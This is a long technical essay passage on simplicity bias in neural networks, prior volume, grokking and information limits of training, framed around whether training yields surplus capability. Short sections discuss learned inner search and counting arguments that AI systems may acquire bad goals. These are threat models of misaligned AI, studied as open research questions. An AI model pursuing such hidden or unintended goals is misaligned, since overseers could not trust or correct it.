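Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output. It can compute almost any of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They drew up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

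The r-th most common function had a probability of roughly 1/(89r). The most common one appeared in about 1% of draws, and the thousandth in about one in 89,000. If this pattern continued through all 2¹²⁸ functions, the probabilities would span about 39 orders of magnitude, but 10 billion draws can only measure the first ten or so of those. Every high-probability function had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Other complexity measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, gave similar results. Simpler labellings also tended to be more common when a four-layer image network with random weights sorted 1,000 photographs into classes.

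These experiments could not show what happens when the bias towards simple functions changes. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, varied this bias by changing σ_w, the spread of the initial weights, from 1 to 8. Their networks had ten layers of tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. When the spread is large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the bias weakens. In ReLU networks, changing the spread made hardly any difference.

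Even a modest weakening of the bias toward simple functions matters, because there are many more complex functions than simple ones. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random draw is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. At σ_w = 1, 100 million draws showed roughly this pattern. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), then between K = 50 and K = 100 the number of functions grows by a factor of 2⁵⁰ while the probability of each falls by a factor of 2⁴⁰, so a draw is about a thousand times as likely to land at K = 100 as at K = 50. At σ_w = 8 most draws were complex, even though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function.

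The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 rows of a truth table and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the network with the weaker bias made many more errors and typically learned a function more complex than the target. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

As with extra abilities that are each unlikely but very numerous, a particular complicated function is astronomically improbable, while a draw that is complicated in some way or other is quite ordinary. Complexity is a poor stand-in for capability, though. Most complicated truth tables are close to random noise and do nothing useful, while some useful methods are short. (Whether general problem-solving methods are among the short ones is a question for later.)

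### A network whose functions are logical formulas

In ordinary networks, researchers can only estimate the prior by sampling. Mingard (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, built a discrete network simple enough to analyse exactly. Each hidden unit checks one clause, such as "x₁ and not x₃". A first-layer weight of 1 means the input must be on, −1 means it must be off, and 0 means it can be either. The output is 1 if any clause holds, and a final switch can invert the output for all inputs. With n inputs, 2ⁿ⁻¹ hidden units are enough to compute every truth table.

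The weights therefore encode a logical formula, and the number of nonzero first-layer weights is the number of inputs in the formula, counting repeats. A function's complexity is the length of the shortest such formula that computes it.

A network with two inputs has two hidden units and four first-layer weights. Each weight can take three values and the switch can take two, so there are 3⁴ × 2 = 162 settings. They divide up as follows.

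| Function | Length of shortest formula | Number of such functions | Settings for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 or always 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| One input, or its opposite | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| AND, OR and their variants | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| XOR and its opposite | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Functions with longer formulas are mostly computed by fewer weight settings. The constant functions are an exception, since they have the shortest formulas but are nearly as rare as XOR.

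With four inputs there are 65,536 functions, and Mingard drew 100 million random settings. The constants were now the most common functions, and probability fell roughly exponentially as formulas grew longer. The draws missed 631 functions, including four-input parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are on. Its shortest formula has eight clauses that each mention all four inputs, so its length is 32. The network has eight hidden units, so each must hold a different clause. The clauses can be arranged in 8! ways out of 3³² settings, so the probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

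The thesis describes this as a prior that exponentially favours short formulas. That is a fair description of the four-input results, but formula length is a much worse guide to probability in larger networks. With seven inputs and 64 hidden units, for example, "copy the first input" has a formula of length one, but to compute it, each unit must either be switched off or include that input with the right sign. The probability of this is about 1/3 per unit, so the function's probability is at most about 3 × 10⁻³¹. A function that is 1 on every row except one needs a formula of length seven, but it is more than 20 orders of magnitude more likely because most random clauses are compatible with it. Mingard's scaling laws show a similar pattern. As inputs are added, parity on a fixed number of them (copying one input is the simplest case) becomes rare much faster than a table with only a few 1s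 does.

Training can strengthen the bias. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, multiplies the posterior probability of a function of complexity K by roughly e^(−λK), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the seven-input experiments, weight decay helped a Bayesian sampler learn parity on up to four of the inputs, but for parity on more inputs it could not make up for the tiny prior probability.

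### How much the bias depends on architecture

As with the discrete network, the bias of ordinary networks depends on their design. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many architectures with two continuous inputs and plotted each network's output as a greyscale image. They scored each image by how rapidly its brightness varied, the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce it, and how well it compressed. The three scores largely agreed.

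Almost all the random ReLU networks produced smooth, simple images, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian units produced much more complex images as depth or weight size increased. The ReLU result is compatible with the even spread of complexity in the Boolean experiments, because a function can vary slowly between nearby points and still have irregular outputs at the 128 corners of a seven-dimensional cube.

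Other components also shifted the bias:

- Residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer, kept complexity low for every type of unit.
- Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a layer, removed the effect of weight size.
- Gating, where the network multiplies internal signals together, raised complexity.
- Width made no difference.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward either slow or rapid variation. With random weights, its outputs looked like static. Gradient descent could train the network, but they found it practically useless.

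The same pattern appeared in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Researchers gave it random weights 1,000 times and had it generate 100 tokens each time. The untrained model tended to generate fairly simple sequences. Replacing its usual units with ReLU units made the sequences simpler, while tanh or sine units made them more complex.

In one of their training experiments, each image showed a handwritten digit next to a band of colour, and either was enough to predict the label. Networks with a strong preference for simplicity relied on the colour. Networks learned to read the digit best when the researchers tuned the architecture to prefer functions of intermediate complexity. This fits the argument that surplus capability is small, since reading digits is the greater ability and the simplicity bias worked against learning it.

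In the other experiment, the label depended on the remainder when a sum of whole numbers was divided by 10, 7 or 4. The label changed more rapidly with smaller divisors. A ReLU network could fit the training examples perfectly for all three divisors, but it succeeded on new examples only for 10. Some networks with other kinds of unit, suitably tuned, succeeded for all three. The rule for 4 is as short as the rule for 10, so the ReLU prior was penalising rapid variation here rather than description length.

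Most of this evidence comes from small networks, but it shows that neural networks do not all share one fixed prior. Teney and colleagues suggest that components such as ReLU became popular because they suit the simple patterns in real data. If so, the architectures in common use have already been selected for that fit, and a result about one prior may not carry over to a design that engineers have tuned for harder tasks.

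### Simple functions can have tiny volumes

The simplicity bound runs in one direction. It rules out complicated functions with large volumes, but it allows simple functions to have tiny volumes or none at all. Even a network that could compute only constant functions would satisfy it. To be sure that a network could learn any simple ability its data called for, one would need something like the reverse inequality,

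P(f) ≥ 2^(−K(f)−c), for every f.

The examples above contradict this. A single unit never computes XOR, and parity is extremely rare in the discrete network, although a one-line program computes it for any number of inputs.

Skalse, who worked on the 2019 theorem, has offered an intuition for both directions. If a function has a large volume, most details of the weights don't matter, so a description can leave them out and the function must be simple. If it has a small volume, nearly every weight has to be just right, and writing out the whole network may be one of the shortest ways to specify the function. The second argument has a gap, because the function may have a much shorter description that has nothing to do with the network, as parity does.

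Skalse accepts this and doesn't claim that all simple functions have large volumes. Skalse's counterexamples include recognising palindromes and copying a binary number from input to output. A fully connected network trained only on odd numbers will not reliably copy even ones, because it has no compact way to represent the rule that each output equals the corresponding input. Skalse suggests that much research on new architectures amounts to making networks able to "see" more kinds of function.

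Valle Pérez and colleagues cite a partial result in the other direction, a statistical lower bound. It says that the functions random draws produce usually have probabilities close to the upper limit, on a logarithmic scale. Some simple functions could still almost never appear, because the bound describes only the functions that random draws tend to produce.

A learner can systematically fail to find a simple ability. Suppose a learner is given the first eight of the 16 rows of four-input parity and chooses the shortest formula that fits. As Mingard points out, it will choose parity on three inputs and then get all eight remaining rows wrong. It misses four-input parity, which is simple to describe in words, because the function is long in the language the learner uses for formulas.

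This seems to support the argument that surplus capability is small, since a short description no longer guarantees that a general method will be easy to find. But it also weakens that argument, which depends on the volume of the more capable passing networks relative to the volume of all passing networks. The simplicity bound sets an upper limit on the probability of each function counted in the first volume, but no lower limit on the second volume. If the architecture can't easily represent the barely sufficient functions, a more capable function with a longer description could still be the more likely result.

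### Bushnaq's error bound

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, approaches the missing direction by asking how well a Bayesian learner predicts when its prior contains at least one good network. The learner starts with a uniform prior over a finite box of weights and predicts a series of yes-or-no labels, updating to the new posterior after each one. Pick any good setting w\* in the box and any tolerance ε. After N labels,

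expected total error ≤ C(w\*, ε) + Nε + expected total error of w\*.

The errors are logarithmic losses in bits, and C is the number of bits of selection needed to get a setting that behaves almost like w\*, meaning that its log-probabilities are within ε of those of w\* on every possible input.

The proof uses the fact that the learner's predictions are a weighted average over all settings. The probability it gives to the whole series of labels is therefore at least the contribution from the settings close to w\*. Those settings make up a share 2^(−C) of the prior, and each does at most Nε bits worse than w\*. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

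Suppose that C is 1,000 bits, ε is 0.001, and w\* loses 0.1 bits per label. After 10,000 labels, the learner has lost at most 1,000 + 10 + 1,000 = 2,010 bits, or about 0.2 per label. After a million, it has lost at most 102,000 bits, or about 0.102 per label, which is close to the 0.1 that w\* loses. So with enough data, the learner's predictions will reflect any ability that helps with prediction and has a reasonable volume.

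The labels have to come from some probabilistic program, but the inputs can come from anywhere, and their source can change partway through. This improves on standard singular learning theory, which assumes that all the data come from one fixed distribution. The drawback is that C counts only settings that agree with w\* on all possible inputs, while the volume behind the learning coefficient includes any setting with a low average loss on the training distribution. C is therefore generally larger. Leaving out inputs that the learner will never receive can reduce it.

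The bound limits only the *total* error of a learner that keeps receiving labels and updating. In the example, the learner could make most of its 1,000 bits of extra error just after the inputs change. A Bayesian learner would then correct itself, but a trained network with fixed weights would not. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that a network trained on four-digit sums will get six-digit sums right on its first attempt. It also doesn't cover gradient descent or a single network drawn from the posterior, because it applies to a learner that averages the predictions of all the settings.

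The bound does not determine how large C is for a method that has a short program. Bushnaq states the link between networks and programs as two conjectures. The first is that a learner that averages over programs does about as well as one that averages over networks, apart from a fixed penalty for describing the architecture. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, since a computer can simulate a network. The second is the converse, and it is the one needed to address the size of C. If true, it would mean that a network learner predicts about as well as any short program that runs within given limits of time and memory, apart from a fixed penalty for simulating a computer inside the network.

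Bushnaq thinks the second conjecture is false in general, because many architectures can't simulate a computer. It might hold for some that can, such as recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs, or transformers (the usual design for language models) that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq tried to prove it for such transformers but had trouble keeping the unused weights from disturbing the simulation, whatever values they take. The attempts so far produce a multiplier above one on the length of the program. With a multiplier of 1.5, for example, a 1,000-bit program would add 1,500 bits to the error bound.

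## Could a general problem-solver be the easiest solution to find?

Premise 2 of the argument is that, among networks that score well enough, the more capable ones take up less volume. A hypothetical example shows how this could be false. Suppose a task has special-purpose solutions, which handle only the cases in the training data, and general ones, which also handle many others. Suppose also that a random draw from the prior is a special-purpose solution with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰ and a general one with probability 2⁻²⁸⁰. Both are very rare, but a network that scores well enough is general with odds of 2²⁰ to one, or about a million to one. Training would then normally produce surplus capability, even if premise 1 is exactly right.

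Numbers like these could arise because a special-purpose solution must store more as the training data grow. Suppose each stored answer takes 10 bits, while the general method takes 280 bits regardless of the number of examples. With 20 examples, a table of answers takes 200 bits, so it has 2⁸⁰ times the volume of the general method. The volumes are equal at 28 examples. At 30, the table takes 300 bits, which gives the odds above. In the four-digit addition problem there are 19,999 possible sums, so each stored answer takes about 14.3 bits and all 992 take about 14,200. If adding by carrying takes a network fewer bits than that, the network is more likely to learn that method than the table.

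A network that adds by carrying has a general method only for addition. A general problem-solver, which could work out what to do with an unfamiliar problem, would be a far bigger surplus and presumably needs far more machinery. Premise 2 could easily fail for the adding network and still hold for the general problem-solver.

### Search as a compressed policy

Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to think that a general problem-solver could be the easiest solution to find. They imagine training a network to get through a single maze. If the maze has 1,000 junctions with two exits each, the list of correct turns takes 1,000 bits, whereas a procedure that explores any maze until it finds the exit takes only a few lines of code. A training process that strongly favours short descriptions might therefore produce a network that can solve every maze, even though it was trained on only one. In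 this sense, a search procedure is a compressed form of the behaviour it produces. Search would not shorten the description for noughts and crosses, because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly.

They also have a toy model of when search pays. Training has P bits of selection to spend on a task with N kinds of situation, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x) of the P bits, and training divides the rest among the N situations. The total selection behind the network's behaviour in any one situation is then

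(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 10,000 bits and each bit of search ability takes 100 of them, so the network can have at most 100 bits of search ability. With ten situations, using none of P for search gives each situation 1,000 bits, while using all of it for search gives each only 100. With 1,000 situations, using none of P for search gives each situation 10 bits, while using all of it for search still gives each 100.

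This repeats the comparison between the table and the adding method, with whole skills in place of single answers. If each skill takes 280 bits and a problem-solver that can work out any of them takes 10,000, the problem-solver needs fewer bits in total once there are 36 skills. The weak point is the assumption that the situations have nothing in common except that search solves them all. Real situations overlap, and a good rule of thumb may cover hundreds of them, which makes the effective N much smaller. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions", and they offer theoretical considerations here instead of experiments. They also suggest that developers could make learned search less likely by keeping each system's task narrow. This fits the surplus argument, which is more plausible for narrow tasks.

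### What search costs inside a network

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* accepts that search procedures are short but argues that training doesn't favor shortness much. Bogosort, its extreme example, sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. It is probably about the shortest sorting program there is, but a list of 20 items would need about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ shuffles on average. Human programmers like short programs because they take less time to write. Gradient descent instead adjusts the weights to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation, perhaps 50 successive steps, so using steps for search leaves fewer for running better rules.

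Loops are also a problem, because an ordinary fully connected network uses each weight only once per input. A computer program stores the body of a loop once and runs it as often as necessary, but the network needs a separate copy for each round, in successive layers. If the body takes 200 bits and runs 40 times, the program needs slightly more than 200 bits, while the network needs 8,000, and training has to get each copy right separately. Transformers apply the same weights to every token, but in parallel, so steps that depend on each other still need different layers.

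This objection is much weaker for networks that can feed their outputs back in. Recurrent networks reuse the same weights at every step. A language model that writes out its reasoning does something similar, because each token it writes becomes input for another pass through the same weights. Such networks need only one copy of a loop's body, however many times the loop runs. Hubinger and colleagues expected in 2019 that networks able to save and recall intermediate results would be more likely to learn search, and many current models have this ability.

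John Wentworth, replying to the essay, objected to its definition of search. The essay defines search as evaluating many candidates and returning the best one, while Wentworth defines it as any procedure that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a good plan. People search in Wentworth's sense, even though they typically consider only a few options and spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. The author replied that such reasoning is "not very search-like".

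Wentworth's definition is the relevant one for surplus capability, because an efficient problem-solver is at least as much of a surplus as a slow one. The essay gives good reasons to doubt that a network will learn to do brute-force search in a single pass, but it doesn't show that efficient general methods take up little volume.

### Short, fast and small

Part of the disagreement is about what "simple" means. Suppose a network has to learn the routes through 1,000 mazes, each with 50 left-or-right turns, and the mazes are regular enough for rules of thumb to work. These numbers are invented, but given 50 turns, a table listing every route would need 50 bits per maze, one for each turn.

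| Solution | Description length (bits) | Successive steps | Parts used at each step | Circuit size (total parts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of routes | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Rules of thumb | 5,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Search | 500 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Circuit size is the number of parts needed if every step has to be built separately. Search has the shortest description, the table is fastest, and the rules of thumb make the smallest circuit, so each is the "simplest" by a different measure.

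The form of the penalty for slowness also matters. A common compromise adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the description length. This adds only 13 bits to the search procedure, and its total of 513 is still easily the lowest. A hard limit of 50 steps would exclude it.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore hypothesise that penalising description length favours learned search and penalising running time disfavours it. Drawing on Christiano's question about minimal circuits, they also offer a conjecture, which they call speculative, that neither the shallowest nor the smallest circuit for a problem can be a searcher. Even if this is true, it only partly supports premise 2, because a circuit can be general without searching. For example, a textbook circuit that adds any two 14-bit numbers, which is enough for four decimal digits, needs about 70 logic gates. A circuit that recognises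 992 arbitrary pairs of these numbers and returns a stored answer for each would need far more.

Prior volume probably behaves more like circuit size than like description length, because every working part needs its own weights to be near suitable values, even if it is a copy of another part. But the match is loose, since some parts tolerate much larger errors in their weights than others. Gradient descent doesn't directly minimise any of the three measures. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* points out in its comments that gradient descent holds time and memory fixed and selects for a low *weight norm* (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Researchers have tested this fourth measure in controlled experiments.

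### Grokking

Sometimes a network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets the new ones right too. This is called *grokking*. It is a convenient test of premise 2 because the same network has a memorising solution first and a general one later, with perfect training accuracy under both.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trained small transformers to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 is 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the networks saw only some of them. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already worked out the general method that such networks learn. The network turns each number into an angle and combines the two angles into the angle of the sum. It then gives each possible answer c a score, which is the total of

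cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over a few values of k. Every term equals 1 when c is the right answer. For a wrong answer, at least some of the terms are usually much lower.

Varma and colleagues use "circuit" for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into scores. The training loss falls when a circuit gives the right answer a higher score, which generally takes larger weights, but weight decay penalises the squared weight norm. An efficient circuit produces high scores with a small norm. The general circuit works on new examples without any change, so the norm it needs for a given score should stay the same as the training set grows. The memorising circuit has to accommodate each new example, so the norm it needs should rise. At some critical size of training set, the two are equally efficient. Above that size, the network can lower its loss by shifting weight from the memorising circuit to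 the general one, even though it already gets every training example right. The shift comes late because the general circuit takes longer to form.

To measure the norm needed for memorising and for the general solution separately, the researchers trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise. For a given score, the norm these networks needed rose with the number of examples. For comparison, the researchers took networks trained on large data sets and checked that the clock method accounted for over 95% of the output. The norm these networks needed did not depend on the number of examples. Results varied a lot between runs, and some memorising circuits were more efficient than some of the general ones.

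Varma and colleagues also reversed grokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until the networks had learned the general method, then continued training them on only a subset of those pairs. Accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%, but when the subset was small enough, the networks lost the general method and their accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero. The subset size at which this happened was nearly the same for every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. When the subset had 800 to 1,000 pairs, some networks ended with about 70% accuracy on the other pairs.

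Below the critical size, this is what we would expect from the surplus argument. The networks had an ability that they no longer needed for their score, and they lost it during training. Above the critical size, training favours the general method instead. A few thousand examples are enough to make that method the more efficient one, and it also solves the thousands of pairs that the network never saw. So whether training favours surplus capability can change with the number of examples alone.

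However, the critical size depends on the network's starting point as well as the task. One network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach 70% accuracy, which the backwards runs reached with half as many. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size "an oversimplified concept", since the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. They also note that their explanation relies on two distinct clusters of solutions with nothing in between. Predicting text, by contrast, draws on many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, which vary widely in efficiency. The surplus in these experiments also never extends beyond addition on a clock, so they are no evidence that a general problem-solver would be an efficient solution.

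### Is weight norm the right measure?

Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues regard as the biggest limitation of their account. They suspect that gradient descent has some other built-in bias that works in the same direction as weight decay. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites a case that is harder for the account to explain, in which Tanishq Kumar and colleagues trained networks on modular addition without weight decay and the weight norm rose as the networks began to generalise. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) used a control with matched norms and concluded that a change in the network's internal representation, not in its norm, immediately precedes generalisation.

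In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Khanh, Viet and colleagues (2026) first let networks train freely on modular addition and recorded the weight norm at which each one grokked. For a given task and strength of weight decay, this norm varied by only 1–2% as they changed the share of pairs used for training. To test the norm's effect, they then repeated the training from the same starting weights, but rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of its usual value. The networks grokked at whatever norm they were held to. Between 0.85 and 1.15 times the usual value, the time they took to grok rose exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling for a 10% increase.

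In these networks, then, the norm affects when grokking happens, not whether it happens, and the general method does not need a particular small norm. The efficiency account could still be right, because the two circuits can compete for a share of a fixed norm, and the more efficient one produces higher scores from the same share. But Khanh and colleagues also list experiments in which penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights produced grokking while the norm grew. Some limit or penalty on the weights seems to favour the general method in these tasks, but it does not have to apply to their norm.

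Premise 2 is about volume, which none of these experiments measures. Low norm and high volume are related, because a bell-curve prior gives more density to smaller weights, but volume also depends on how precisely the weights have to be set. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* comes closer to measuring volume by estimating the local learning coefficient during training. It covers 100 runs of a network learning to add on a clock with 53 hours. The network has 1,024 hidden units, each of which squares its input. The estimate peaked after the network had memorised the training set, then fell as accuracy on new pairs rose. A lower coefficient means that volume shrinks more slowly as the permitted loss falls, so the fall in the estimate suggests that the general solution has the larger volume.

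The paper's formulas are less helpful than its measurements. For this network, they give a coefficient of no more than about 27,000 for the memorising solution and about 81,000 for a generic general solution, which is the opposite order from the measurements. The two figures aren't really comparable, because the first treats one layer of weights as frozen. The paper also says the second may be too high for real trained networks, for instance if some hidden units are redundant. The evidence for a larger volume is therefore the measured fall, and the estimates behind it have the weaknesses described earlier.

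### What to count

Counting functions does not settle premise 2. Nearly all the functions that give the right answers to the 992 addition problems are useless on other pairs, yet networks trained on the problem do generalise. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope use the inference that a trained network is presumably useless on other pairs too to parody a similar argument about AI systems' goals. That argument infers that an AI will probably have a bad goal from the large number of possible bad goals. They blame both arguments on the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities, and they think it is invalid.

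Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth both defended a corrected version of the count. It works like Bushnaq's comparison of programs of a fixed length, in which each bit a program saves doubles the number of versions of it. If the table uses 14,200 bits and a general adding method uses 1,000, there are 2¹³²⁰⁰ times as many programs that add as programs that contain the table, even though addition is only one of an astronomical number of functions. Counting programs instead of functions therefore reverses the prediction, so that learners are expected to generalise.

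One commenter called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin" for this reason. Another asked what counting adds once simplicity has set the weights. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly all guesses about its chance of heads are wrong, but 0.6 is still a good guess. Belrose and Pope had raised a related difficulty in the essay. If a "simple" solution is just one with a short description in a language that gives likely things short descriptions, then "simple" means "likely" and explains nothing. If it means something else, someone has to find out what networks are biased towards.

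*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the point with a nineteenth-century puzzle, Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the sides of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if it crosses a random radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how the chord is chosen.

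Programmers do specify how a neural network's starting weights are chosen, so prior volume doesn't depend on a principle of indifference. This makes prior volume a much better thing to count than functions or goals. But the prior describes the start of training, and volume predicts the end only to the extent that premise 1 is true. In the discussion of the 2026 post, one commenter proposed counting all the possible weight settings of a gigantic transformer, and expected only a vanishing fraction of the superintelligent ones to be friendly. The post's author replied that, of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishing fraction would give it legs, yet clever animals with legs evolved without great difficulty.

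## Limited optimisation: what training can and cannot reach

Premise 4 is that optimisation is too limited to make up for a large difference in volume. This might be true because the training data don't contain enough information to pick out a more capable network, or because gradient descent fails to find one even when they do.

### The information budget

For an exact Bayesian learner, a short derivation gives the limit on information. Write φ(w) for the prior and L(w) for the total loss of the weights w on all the training data. The posterior is

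p(w) = φ(w) e^(−L(w)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(−L) over the prior. The *divergence* of the posterior from the prior measures how much information the weights have taken in. It is the posterior average of log(p(w)/φ(w)), and substituting the formula for p(w) gives

divergence = −log Z − (average L under the posterior).

The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so −log Z is at most the average of L under the prior. Therefore

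divergence ≤ (average L under the prior) − (average L under the posterior).

So the weights gain at most as much information as the total reduction in loss on the data, relative to random networks. For the cruder threshold posterior, the divergence equals the number of bits of selection.

Suppose a language model trains on a billion tokens. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and it initially assigns them equal probability, its loss starts at 10.8 nats per token. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) If training reduces the loss to 3.8, the reduction is 7 nats per token, or 7 billion nats in total, so the weights can take in at most about 10¹⁰ bits.

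The true figure can be much lower than the loss saved. For example, one of 1,024 equally likely networks might predict a series of yes-or-no labels perfectly, while the others give every label a probability of 1/2. After 100 labels, the learner assigns almost all its probability to the right network. Identifying that network took 10 bits, but the loss saved is about 100 bits, because the network keeps saving one bit per label long after the learner has identified it.

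The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each token supplies at most 16 bits of information at the start of pre-training, the stage when a language model learns to predict text. For most of pre-training, each token supplies only about 3 bits, because the model can already guess much of what comes next.

These are large budgets. In the earlier invented example, a much more capable network needed 100 extra bits, which 34 tokens could supply at 3 bits each. But the data supply bits only for things that lower the loss on them.

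### Guesses and rewards

Random search supplies far fewer bits. Picking the best of N random draws supplies log₂ N bits, so a million draws supply 20 bits and a trillion supply 40. This holds however "best" is defined. If a single draw has some property with probability V, the chance that any of N draws has it is at most N × V. For a million draws and a property that takes 50 bits (V = 2⁻⁵⁰), this upper bound is 2²⁰ × 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a billion. Supplying 3 billion bits would require a number of draws about 900 million digits long.

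Reinforcement learning from a pass-or-fail reward falls somewhere in between. If the network succeeds with probability p, the result of one attempt carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 1/2, and only 0.08 bits when p is 1% or 99%. A network that never succeeds learns nothing from its rewards. An attempt may also be very long. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative puts attempts at hard reasoning problems at over 10,000 tokens, which works out at less than 0.0001 bits per token.

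Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* adds up the bits that rewards supply over whole training runs, at most one per attempt. One of the company's own runs used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, so it received at most 5.3 million bits. At 3 bits per token, pre-training would supply the first amount in about 107,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and the second in about 1.8 million tokens.

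The company also tested whether models absorb so little from reinforcement learning. It used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. For a model with 8 billion weights, the smallest standard add-on has about 3 million adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, training this add-on worked as well as adjusting every weight. When the model had to imitate example texts, small add-ons fell behind after training on enough data, as one would expect if imitation requires storing much more.

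### Abilities that cost very few bits

Limited optimisation does not always keep capability low, because a very small change to a network is sometimes enough to make it more capable. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the add-on to 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total. They applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, and rewarded the model for correct answers to school-level word problems. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. The run involved about 90,000 attempts, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, but the add-on could store only 208.

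Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions gave only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because a worked solution mixes useful steps with incidental wording, without marking which is which. A reward depends only on success, so over many attempts the useful features add up and the rest cancel out.

Some of the gain may come from formatting, since the same model scores 88% on the same problems before training in the paper's other set of results. But scores on the harder tests in that set also improved. Across six maths benchmarks, training the 13 numbers raised the model's average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while retraining all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%.

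The 208 bits describe only the change to a model that already knew a great deal. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning works on language models because the few bits it provides all concern success at the task and because pre-training has left the model close to a solution. The same number of bits could not teach a network a language from scratch. The number of bits needed to learn an ability therefore depends on what the network can already do. Learning to solve these word problems from random weights might take billions of bits.

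This makes it hard to turn a budget into a limit on surplus capability. A budget of 320,000 bits is too small for an ability that requires a million, but it could in principle cover 1,500 abilities that require 208 each. Other abilities, such as adding unseen pairs of numbers by carrying, require no extra bits.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay expects the limit to affect breadth. It notes that models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had abilities their developers did not know about until the public tried them. It predicts far fewer such surprises as more training comes from rewards, because the bits go to the tasks that developers chose. Surplus capability would then shrink relative to the score, but the essay offers this as a hypothesis and does not measure it directly.

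### Why gradient descent can exceed the budget

The derivation applies to a learner that reweights every possible network exactly. Gradient descent instead moves a single network downhill, and it can narrow the distribution of weights by more than it reduces the loss. For example, dividing the loss by 1,000 and multiplying the step size by 1,000 leaves the path of gradient descent unchanged but lowers the Bayesian ceiling by a factor of 1,000.

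Weight decay gives a cruder example. If it shrinks a million unused weights to a thousandth of their initial spread, the divergence from the prior is about 9 million bits, but those bits contain no information about the data and don't make the network more capable.

A weaker limit holds for any training procedure: the weights can't contain more information about the data than the data themselves contain. But capability is not the same as information about data. For example, the rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position, and a program with enough computation can use them to play strongly.

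### What a task demands beyond its data

The data may also leave many solutions open. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, define a measure of how much more information is necessary. It is

−log P(low error on new data | fits the training data),

where P refers to a random draw from some broad space of functions. If one in 1,024 functions that fit the training data also works on new data, the task demands 10 bits beyond its data. Those bits have to come from the design of the network and its training. This is close to the number that the surplus argument needs, since it measures how rare an extra ability is among networks that already meet the training score.

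The 2023 estimate for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs to sort into classes, is about 10⁴¹ bits. It is based on a space of all functions that vary no faster than they must to tell the classes apart. The dimension of this space grows exponentially with the number of ways in which the inputs can vary, but each training example removes only one dimension per class. With ten classes, 50,000 examples remove 500,000 dimensions, a negligible share of a space with more than 10³⁰.

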